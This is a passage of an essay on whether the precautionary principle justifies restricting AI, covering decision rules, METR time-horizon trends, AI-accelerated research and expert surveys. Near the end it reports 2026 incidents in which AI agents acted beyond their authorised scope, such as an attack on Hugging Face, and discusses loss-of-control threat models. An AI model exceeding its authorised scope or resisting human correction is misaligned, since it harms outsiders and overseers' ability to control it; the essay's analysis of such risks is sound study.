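Precaution can also be a matter of degree. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes two attitudes that might lead people to focus on the worst case. Someone who is ambiguity averse can't assign precise probabilities and so decides as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Someone who is risk avoidant gives extra weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are precise. Buchak also distinguishes the two in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, where either attitude can give a donor good reason to split her money between charities.

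In the machine case, an ambiguity-averse person who thinks the chance of losing control is somewhere between 1% and 20% decides as though it were 20%, and favors restricting capability growth. If new research narrowed the range to between 1% and 5%, she would let growth continue. Her caution comes from uncertainty about the risk, so better evidence can remove it.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, accounts for risk avoidance by starting from the worst outcome of an option and adding each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. The value of continuing is then −1,000 + 1,100 × r(1 − p), where p is the chance of losing control. If r leaves probabilities unchanged, this is ordinary expected value. If r squares them, good outcomes count for less, and continuing at a 5% chance of losing control is worth about −7 instead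 of 45. The threshold for restriction falls from 7.3% to about 3.7%.

Buchak thinks people can reasonably differ about how much extra weight to give to worse outcomes, but only within limits. She tentatively puts the cautious limit at caring about the worse half of possible outcomes roughly five times as much as the better half. A function close to this limit would lower the threshold in the matrix to about 3.0%. She considers it unreasonable to put all the weight on the worst outcome, as maximin does. Her theory also satisfies Peterson's conditions as long as improving one's chances always makes a gamble better, which maximin doesn't guarantee.

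Buchak considers risk avoidance the better foundation for the precautionary principle. This seems right for machines, because the case for restriction would not fail merely because someone had measured the danger. A government still needs a reason to adopt one person's caution when many of its citizens would take the gamble. Buchak argues that anyone who chooses for other people, without knowing how they feel about risk, should assume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. For example, a carpool driver with broken seatbelts needs her passengers' permission to drive them, but not to arrive late because she was fixing the belts.

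In the climate case, this favours strict limits on emissions, because most of the harm would fall on the many future people whom we can't ask about the risks they would accept. The argument applies only partly to AI. A company that builds a dangerous system is taking a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. But if the danger is only a few years away, many of those people are alive now, and governments could find out what risks they are willing to take. Buchak also admits that she doesn't know why people should have less reason to complain when someone is too cautious on their behalf than when someone takes too much risk. An overcautious driver may only make one passenger late for work, but a passenger on the way to hospital might have good reason to complain about the delay.

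## How far can past machine progress be extrapolated?

The chance of losing control of machines depends partly on how capable they become, and supporters of restriction estimate future capability from past progress. The extrapolation premise combines three claims: machine progress will continue, it will reach a particular level of capability, and machines at that level will be dangerous. Either of the first two can be true while the next is false. If a machine's yearly improvement halved every year, it would improve forever, but its total gain would never exceed twice the first year's. Chess programs have been able to beat the best human players since the 1990s without endangering anyone.

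### Is it enough that nothing guarantees a stop?

Butler's professor mostly relies on the claim that nothing guarantees machine progress will stop, which is weaker than predicting that it will continue. That prediction would need evidence about the causes of progress, such as money, chips and ideas, and reasons to expect them to last. The weaker claim stands until somebody demonstrates a ceiling on machine capability, and nobody has. The human brain is a physical thing with human intelligence, so any ceiling is probably no lower than that. But the lack of a guarantee that progress will stop doesn't make continued progress likely.

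The weaker claim can support some kinds of restriction better than others. In the matrix from the previous section, restricting had the higher expected value once the chance of losing control passed 7.3%. That calculation assumed that machines would become capable enough for the danger to arise. Suppose instead that they have a chance q of reaching that level, and that people have a chance p of losing control if they do. A ban on superintelligence alone gives up no benefits if progress stops short, because nobody could have built what it forbids. Leaving aside the cost of enforcement, q therefore doesn't affect the choice, and the ban is better whenever p exceeds 7.3%.

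Under a restriction on all capability growth, people lose the 80 units even if progress would have stopped anyway. The restriction is better only if q × p exceeds 7.3%, so p has to exceed about 14.5% if q is 50%, and 73% if q is 10%.

So banning a distant capability requires less evidence about future progress than slowing development today, although it sounds more drastic. This advantage is smaller in practice because regulators would have to stop some training runs without knowing whether those runs would have produced superintelligence, and people would lose some useful systems as a result. Anyone who wants to slow present development needs an estimate of q, which should start from the measured trends.

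### How long a task can an AI system complete?

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR introduced the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve:

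ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b log₂ t

Here P is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are constants that METR estimates for each model. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which P is one half.

METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. This is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours. The odds of success are even at 16 hours and four to one at 4 hours, so they halve each time the task doubles in length. At that rate, the model would complete about 94% of one-hour tasks and, if the pattern held for much longer tasks, 20% of 64-hour tasks.

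The values below come mostly from the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (confidence interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Roughly 16 hours |

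From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, or one doubling about every 4.7 months. METR's own doubling times depend on the period and the tasks. In a 2025 paper, it found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster growth since 2024. METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. When it re-estimated models it had already tested, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models themselves had not improved.

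A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI system can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model completes half of its attempts at every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

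The human times are uncertain too. METR thinks they are probably too long, because its contractors know less about each task than a professional doing similar work in a familiar job. A review on the blog emptysqua.re criticises METR for stopping human attempts at eight hours and counting only the successful ones. This makes the times too short, because the average leaves out the people who would have needed longest. Neither error affects the doubling time much if it is the same size for short and long tasks, but the eight-hour limit matters mainly for long ones.

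### When a model outgrows the test

To measure a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few failures to show the limit of its ability, so the confidence interval reaches 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite. METR had introduced the suite in March 2025 and later enlarged it, but within about fourteen months it had lost much of its use for measuring the most capable models.

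METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that time horizons keep doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

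Models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but less well where nobody can quickly judge the work. If this explains the gap, the steepest trends come from the tasks best suited to this training.

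METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons, though the data were often less robust. The growth rate therefore carries over to other fields better than any particular horizon does.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a broader measure that combines results from many benchmark tests into a single score. A Russian report on OpenAI's research, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch's estimate of frontier progress as 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's, from its internal version of the index, as 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five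 points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months at 14 points a year, and about every 3.7 months at 16.4. These results fit METR's but don't independently confirm them, because the rule of thumb comes from METR's data.

### Extrapolating from 12 hours

Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours. If that horizon doubles every four months, in a year it will reach 12 × 2³ = 96 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. If it doubles every seven months, in a year it will reach 12 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 39 hours, or about one working week.

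The starting value is even less certain. With METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours, doubling every four months gives anything from 40 to 528 hours after a year. The doubling time matters more over longer periods. After three years, the faster trend reaches 6,144 hours, about three years of full-time work, while the slower one reaches about 424 hours, less than eleven weeks. A policy that depends on what machines can do in 2029 therefore depends heavily on which years the forecaster chose to fit.

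So far the faster trend has been more accurate. If GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, really has a time horizon of about a working week, models reached that level in seven months, whereas it would have taken a year on the slower trend. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks during that period.

To predict from these numbers that machines will reach a dangerous level, a forecaster would have to know where that level falls on the same scale. Nobody knows whether it is 100 hours, 10,000 hours, or something that can't be measured in hours.

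### Curves that flattened

Rapid progress in engineering has slowed sharply before. The clock speed of processors rose about a thousandfold between the early 1970s and the early 2000s, then almost stopped rising because faster chips overheated. Aircraft went from about 50 kilometres an hour in 1903 to more than 3,500 in 1976, when an American SR-71 spy plane set a record for crewed jets that still stands. Extending either trend by another thirty years would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

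But overall progress can continue after one of these curves levels off. Computers kept improving after clock speeds levelled off, because manufacturers put several processors on a chip. Aircraft speeds levelled off largely because few customers would pay to fly faster. Engineers can usually explain why a curve levelled off, but find it much harder to predict when one will.

METR considered fitting a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a ceiling, but decided against it because it had seen no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve also looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a good reason not to publish an estimate, but it also means that the good fit of an exponential so far is weak evidence that no ceiling is near.

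Companies could run short of the electricity, advanced chips and data needed to train larger models, and power plants and chip factories take years to build. Spending on computing power also can't grow faster than the economy indefinitely. The recent pace of progress may also be partly temporary, because companies increased reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, from a small share of their computing power. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power.

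So far there is little evidence of an imminent shortage. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the following year. METR's researchers were not confident in this conclusion, because they changed their minds about particular bottlenecks several times as they received more data.

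### The record of forecasts

The best-known failed prediction came from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who said in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Critics have cited it ever since, with some justification, as a warning against enthusiasm.

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress at least as often as they have overestimated it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, and AI experts how likely an AI system was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3%, and the AI experts at 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

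Extrapolating a trend can still underestimate progress. Researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Only months after their data ended, their paper *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is uncertain because Astra came close to the top of their task suite.

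The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, may instead have overestimated progress. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI systems would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Naam compares this with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He estimates that agents complete 80% of tasks lasting about nine minutes at Google and about sixteen at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. By these estimates, the scenario overstated the length of real tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than a hundred. The group had warned that performance on real work might lag behind benchmarks, and it has since updated its forecasts.

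Yet thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that AI is speeding up AI research several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The same scenario therefore looks late on one measure and early on another. These cases suggest that people underestimate how fast AI systems will pass tests and overestimate how useful they will be at work afterwards, though there are too few cases to be sure.

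The length of task an agent can handle also depends on how often it has to succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026 agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The same agents that reach 80% only on tasks of about sixteen minutes complete nearly half of tasks about ten times as long. By October they did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so at those success rates the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months.

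Naam finds much slower growth at an 80% success rate, and an employer who can't check an agent's work will care more about that figure. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the kinds of task they hand over as the models improved, which could bias the trend at either success rate.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, progress could be faster than any curve fitted to past data would predict. METR's investigation at Anthropic is the most detailed evidence on whether this is happening. From August to October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time researchers interviewed staff and examined benchmark scores, training data and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised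 if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's central estimate, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

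METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of it, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, so outsiders can't check this guess. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was contributing.

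Naam is less impressed, attributing much of the acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. Their analysis does not establish how much of it came from AI.

Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model gave METR a much higher figure, reporting that they were on average around twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. Self-reports from informal polls deserve little trust. But even if these were accurate for the whole company, they would mean that a twelvefold increase in productivity had produced only about twice the progress, as one would expect if the extra work ran into diminishing returns or had to wait for experiments.

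The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a smaller METR study that found something similar with agents working alone. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very fast. The volunteers' work had cost roughly $2,500 for each further 1% of speed. The best two models gained about 1% and 1.5%, and METR estimated that no model remained cheaper than a person beyond a budget of $3,300. Newer models may do better, as might agents that start from a less optimized program.

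In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving machines could sustain accelerating growth, because research has diminishing returns, with good ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. One of his examples is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Economists have estimated that maintaining that pace in recent years took about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

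But transistor counts did keep doubling, because the industry kept hiring researchers. Diminishing returns slow progress only if the amount of research needed for each advance grows faster than the supply of research, and AI systems could increase that supply very quickly. Suppose each generation of models doubles the research a company can do in a month. If each generation also takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the gaps between generations shrink from 12 months to 9 and then to under 7. If it takes three times as much, the gaps grow from 12 months to 18 and then to 27. Thorstad's argument depends on the second case, and examples from industries that relied on human researchers can't show that this case applies to AI.

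Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into steps. Better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. He thinks METR's results make the first step look much stronger than he had believed. They also count against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel the benefit of extra labour almost immediately. Such a shortage could still do so later, and he considers runaway acceleration far from inevitable. His conclusion seems about right, because there is now fairly good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but not that the speed-up will be self-reinforcing.

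### From capability to harm

Even if the steepest trend holds, it describes only what AI systems can do when somebody gives them a task. A time horizon doesn't measure what a system aims at, whether it will stay within its instructions, or which computers, accounts and machines its operators have connected it to. Two models with the same horizon could differ in all of these, and a less capable model with access to a bank's payment system might do more damage than a more capable one in a sealed test.

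METR itself assesses capability and harm separately. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed that threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

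The trend is more direct evidence about some harms than about others. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, where an attack either works or doesn't, so breaking into computers is close to what METR measures. Deceiving a government for months, or running a factory against its owners' wishes, takes a kind of judgment that the models METR tested still did poorly on. A longer horizon makes a model more able to carry out an attack, but doesn't give it a goal that would lead it to attack.

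## How plausible must the danger be, and can precaution forbid the restriction too?

Nobody has shown that more capable machines would escape human control, and a precautionary argument doesn't require anyone to show it. But if imagining a catastrophe were enough to justify preventing it, governments would have to switch off 5G phone networks. Some people fear that these networks will cause mass illness, though there is no credible scientific basis for expecting it. Defenders of precaution therefore add a plausibility requirement, which says that a danger must meet some minimum standard of credibility before it triggers precaution.

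It is hard to say how much evidence of danger regulators should require, a difficulty Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. The more evidence regulators demand, the less they can use the precautionary principle under scientific uncertainty, which is where they need it. If they demand very little, they end up acting on hunches, and hunches about harm have often been wrong. For many years, for example, people thought forest fires always damaged the environment, but ecologists now disagree.

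### What makes a danger credible?

Gardiner asks only that outcomes be "realistic" in some appropriate sense, which he leaves fairly open. The bioethicist David Resnik is more definite. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wants scientific arguments for a threat, judged by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, analogy and precedent. A threat can be plausible in his sense even if people think it will almost certainly never happen. Analogy can't be enough by itself, because Butler's professor could then prove his case just with his analogy of the potato in the cellar.

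Henry Shue, a philosopher who writes about climate change, calls the condition an "anti-paranoia requirement". He asks whether people understand the mechanism that would cause the losses and whether the conditions for it are building up, but he doesn't ask for a precise probability. If both are true, the losses would be massive, and the cost of prevention is not excessive, he thinks people should act promptly.

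Regulators often prefer to act only on dangers above a minimum probability. In the 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration argued that many substances can in principle cause cancer, but that some are so unlikely to do so in the quantities people consume that the risk should be ignored. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, give the example of food additives with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion.

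Other writers on climate risk ask whether a harm is a real possibility, even if scientists can give only a wide range of probabilities. They look for independent lines of evidence, agreement among experts, historical precedents and a good understanding of how the system works. The table applies each standard to the danger that people lose control of AI.

| Standard | What would be enough | Does the present evidence meet it? |
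|---|---|---|
| Realistic outcome (Gardiner) | A coherent account of how people could lose control, which informed people take seriously | Yes |
| Anti-paranoia requirement (Shue) | A known mechanism, with its conditions building up | Partly. Agents are becoming more capable, but nobody knows whether one could defeat a sustained human response |
| Minimum probability | A trustworthy estimate above the chosen number | Most published estimates are high enough, but nobody can check them |
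| Real possibility | Several independent lines of evidence, including precedents | Partly. There are small precedents, but experts disagree widely |

Shue's standard is probably the most useful for AI because it depends on things researchers can investigate, such as whether AI systems pursue aims that nobody gave them, whether they resist correction, and how much access operators give them. People would have to agree on an estimate before they could apply a minimum probability, even though that standard looks more exact.

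### How sure must anyone be of the estimate?

Carter and Peterson conclude that defenders of precaution have no good way to combine the estimated probability of a harm with the probability that the estimate is right. Suppose a scientist puts the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, but there is only a 1% chance that her assessment is right. They consider multiplying the two numbers, which gives one in 100 billion. That can't be right, because the substance would look safer the less anyone trusted the assessment. They also consider setting a separate threshold for each number, but then a tiny change in the scientist's confidence could reverse the verdict, even if the estimated risk had become much smaller.

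The multiplication goes wrong because it leaves out the 99% chance that the assessment is mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the full sum in 2010, in a paper on risks such as those people feared from particle colliders:

chance of harm = (chance the argument is sound × chance of harm if it is) + (chance the argument is flawed × chance of harm if it is)

If the substance has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing cancer when the assessment is wrong, the total is about 0.1%, nearly a million times the scientist's figure. This doesn't completely solve the puzzle, because somebody still has to estimate the harm if the best argument has failed.

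The same calculation makes it hard to dismiss the danger from machines with great confidence. Suppose a sceptic argues that the chance of losing control is one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that her argument is flawed. If the chance of losing control would be 5% in that case, the overall chance is about 0.5%. Very high estimates come down in the same way, since the arguments for near-certain disaster may also be flawed.

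An estimate may also have caution built into it already, which brings back the problem of double-counting. In a review of Steel's book, Manson complains that cautious scientists would pass inflated risk estimates to cautious regulators, who would then apply a cautious rule. He doesn't think such an approval process would be fair.

Many defenders of precaution use a sliding scale that requires less evidence for worse harms. Carter and Peterson ask who decides how bad a harm is. An environmental agency may consider the extinction of a species of salmon in Alaska a grave loss, while a construction company that wants to build there may not. Such disagreement is less of a problem for human extinction, which nearly everyone considers terrible, than for the loss of rank that Butler's professor feared, since some of his opponents expected to live better under the machines.

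### Tiny chances of vast harm

A sliding scale needs a minimum standard of evidence, or a large enough harm would require no evidence at all. In the two-option matrix, if losing control does H units of harm instead of 1,000, restricting has the higher expected value once the chance of losing control exceeds 80/(100 + H). Raising H from 1,000 to a million lowers this threshold from 7.3% to 0.008%, and raising it to a billion lowers it to about one in 12.5 million. Values this large aren't absurd if one counts the people who would never be born after an extinction.

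If a large enough harm can outweigh a tiny probability, anyone can justify restriction on almost no evidence by naming a larger harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet in exchange for an enormous reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until it outweighs Pascal's disbelief.

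One response is to ignore probabilities below some minimum. This answers the mugger's argument, but the minimum is somewhat arbitrary, and a developer could split one serious risk into a thousand small ones that each fall below it. Another response is to limit how bad any outcome can be rated. If H can't exceed 10,000, the threshold in the matrix never falls below about 0.8%. But then a disaster that killed a thousand times as many people as another might count as hardly any worse. Philosophers still disagree about which response to accept.

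Pascal's mugging is a good objection to someone who says that even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would justify a ban. Most supporters of restriction don't need to answer it, because they think the chance of losing control is several per cent or more. People buy insurance and wear seatbelts against dangers of a few per cent or less, and this is widely considered reasonable.

### Do risks of total ruin need their own rule?

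Nassim Taleb, a writer on probability and risk, and four co-authors argued in 2014 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down when the possible loss is total. A gambler who can lose only his stake may average his losses against his wins, but a gambler who loses everything can't play again. If each bet has a chance p of ruining him, the chance that he is ruined within n bets is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

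which approaches certainty as n grows. Suppose each new generation of frontier AI carried a 1% chance of permanent catastrophe. After ten generations the total chance would be 9.6%, and after seventy it would be just over a half. A regulator who judged each release by itself might approve all seventy.

Taleb and his co-authors reserve the precautionary principle for harms that can spread through a whole system and end in ruin. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* makes a similar distinction. The worst that can happen to someone crossing a road is being run over, which is very bad for her but isn't a catastrophe, so she can manage the risk in the ordinary way. Uncontrolled AI looks much more like a spreading harm, because software can copy itself between computers and nobody knows an upper limit on the damage.

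The argument is a good reason to judge a policy of repeated releases as a whole, but it doesn't show that ruin is inevitable, because the risk may fall as developers learn. If the chance of catastrophe started at 1% and halved with each generation, the total risk would stay below 2% however many generations there were. The outcome then depends mainly on whether safety improves faster than capability grows, which can't be worked out from the formula.

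The ruin rule also needs its own plausibility requirement. Taleb and his co-authors applied it to genetically modified crops, which most scientists who study their safety consider no more dangerous than other crops. If the rule applies whenever a harm could conceivably spread, it covers too many things. People may also face a risk of ruin whichever way they choose. A state might start a nuclear war to enforce a ban on AI, or a ban might leave people without the means to stop a pandemic. A rule against all risks of ruin would then forbid both banning AI and allowing it.

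### What do AI researchers believe?

In late 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other respondents were asked a narrower question, how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

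The narrower outcome is one way for the broader one to happen, so it can't be more likely. Its higher median suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording instead of reporting a settled view. With the values in the matrix, someone who maximises expected value would continue at 5% and restrict at 10%, so the choice could depend on how the survey phrased the question. Only about 15% of the invited researchers took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

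Estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 exercise were lower. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The superforecasters were also further off than the experts about AI's progress at the Mathematical Olympiad. That error is a reason to doubt their judgment of how fast AI improves, but it is weaker evidence against their view that people would survive it.

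These surveys are good evidence that informed people don't regard the danger as a fantasy, which is roughly what Gardiner's standard requires. But they don't reliably show how large it is, because nobody has a proven record of estimating the risk of human extinction. The surveys also predate the AI agents of 2026.

### What did the incidents of 2026 add?

In several cases in 2026, AI agents acted outside the scope their operators had authorised. The best known is the July attack on Hugging Face. Before then, critics could object that the argument that people might lose control of AI rested entirely on theory and artificial demonstrations. Now there are real cases of agents harming outsiders in ways nobody had asked for. Under Shue's standard, these cases are evidence for the beginning of the mechanism, but not for the rest of it, in which agents keep control of what they have taken while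 people try to stop them.

Sceptics reply that an agent going further than it should have in a badly set up test does not amount to a takeover, and that the remedy is to set up tests properly. They add that an agent can attack the wrong computer without any wish for power, just as a guided missile can hit the wrong building. The harm was also limited, and people could still study what had happened and correct it.

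Most of this is true, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. People could lose control through error as well as through a machine's hostility, and companies will keep making configuration errors. A more capable agent that escaped from an equally bad test could do much more damage. But the sceptics are right that a testing error is a more direct argument for better testing than for a ban.

How much the incidents should change anyone's estimate depends on how likely they would have been if advanced machines were going to prove controllable. Suppose someone starts at 5% and thinks such incidents had an 80% chance of occurring if people are going to lose control, and a 40% chance if they aren't. Bayes' rule multiplies her original odds by the ratio of those two chances, which raises her estimate to about 9.5%. A sceptic who also starts at 5%, but thinks careless testing would probably have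 produced the incidents anyway, might replace the 40% with 70%, which raises his estimate only to about 5.7%. Only her estimate passes the 7.3% threshold, although they agree about everything that happened in July.

### Can precaution condemn the remedy?

Even if the danger is plausible, restricting machine capability may be dangerous too. Manson calls one version of the precautionary principle the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies preventing it. As Turner and Hartzell explain, he compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in the Christian God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. The traditional reply is that there might instead be a god who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe out of fear. Similarly, any precaution might lead to a catastrophe in the long run. A ban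 on superintelligence, for example, might prevent the only discovery that could have saved humanity from a later disaster.

Sunstein's paralysis objection applies to smaller dangers as well. He attacks a strong principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Both regulating and failing to regulate create such risks, so the principle forbids both and leaves no permissible option.

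Maximin avoids this form of paralysis because it always picks the option with the better worst case, unless there is a tie. But considering a new worst case can reverse the choice. Suppose machines prove uncontrollable and the least careful developer secretly breaks the ban while the others keep to it. The careful developers have then lost their lead, and people have fewer good systems to defend themselves with and have given up benefits in the meantime. The matrix below values this outcome at −1,200, slightly worse than losing control without a ban.

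| | Machines prove controllable | Machines prove uncontrollable, and a ban would hold | Machines prove uncontrollable, and the least careful developer would secretly break a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | 20 | 20 | −1,200 |

The worst outcome of restricting is now −1,200, and the worst outcome of continuing is still −1,000, so a person who follows maximin continues. She does so even if she thinks a secret breach has a one-in-a-million chance. An opponent could then add a column in which an unrestricted race between states ends in a war worth −1,500, and she would have to switch back to restricting.

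The other rules are steadier. Under minimax regret, the largest regret from continuing is 1,020, and the largest from restricting is 200, so restriction still wins. For expected value, let p be the chance that machines prove uncontrollable, and b the chance that someone would break the ban if they did. Restricting has the higher expected value when

p × (1,100 − 1,220b) > 80

If b, the chance of a breach, is zero, p has to exceed 7.3%, as before. If b is 25%, p has to exceed about 10%, and if b is 50%, about 16%. If b is above about 84%, restriction is worse however dangerous the machines are. The likelihood of a secret breach depends mostly on how well inspectors could detect one.

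### How well do the replies work?

The economist Randall says that Sunstein's objection assumes that any risk triggers precaution and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to serious threats. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in past cases of asbestos and similar hazards, the harms from regulating and from failing to regulate were usually far from equal. Randall accepts that a precaution should not leave people facing a greater threat overall. His version of the principle requires credible scientific evidence of a disproportionate harm before anyone goes beyond ordinary risk management.

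Requiring a threshold of evidence is a good answer to Manson's catastrophe principle. Someone who imagines that a ban on superintelligence will cause a plague has to provide evidence for it, just as supporters of the ban have to provide evidence that people could lose control. But Steel points out that if the harm from a precaution reaches the same threshold, the precautionary principle again contradicts itself, recommending both for and against the precaution.

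Steel also rejects Sandin's suggestion that a precaution should be judged only against the danger it is meant to prevent. On this view, giving a patient antibiotics before surgery would be judged against the risk of infection, but not against the spread of resistant bacteria. Steel replies that there is no good reason to leave a plausible and serious harm out of the decision. For AI, Sandin's approach would mean planning a ban without asking whether enforcing it might start a war.

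Others argue that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it, so the harms of a dangerous technology count for more than the harms of restricting it. Steel replies that the reverse is true for governments, because regulating is itself an action and the harms it causes fall under the stronger duty. A state that started a war over a data centre, for example, could hardly excuse itself by saying that it was only trying to prevent something worse.

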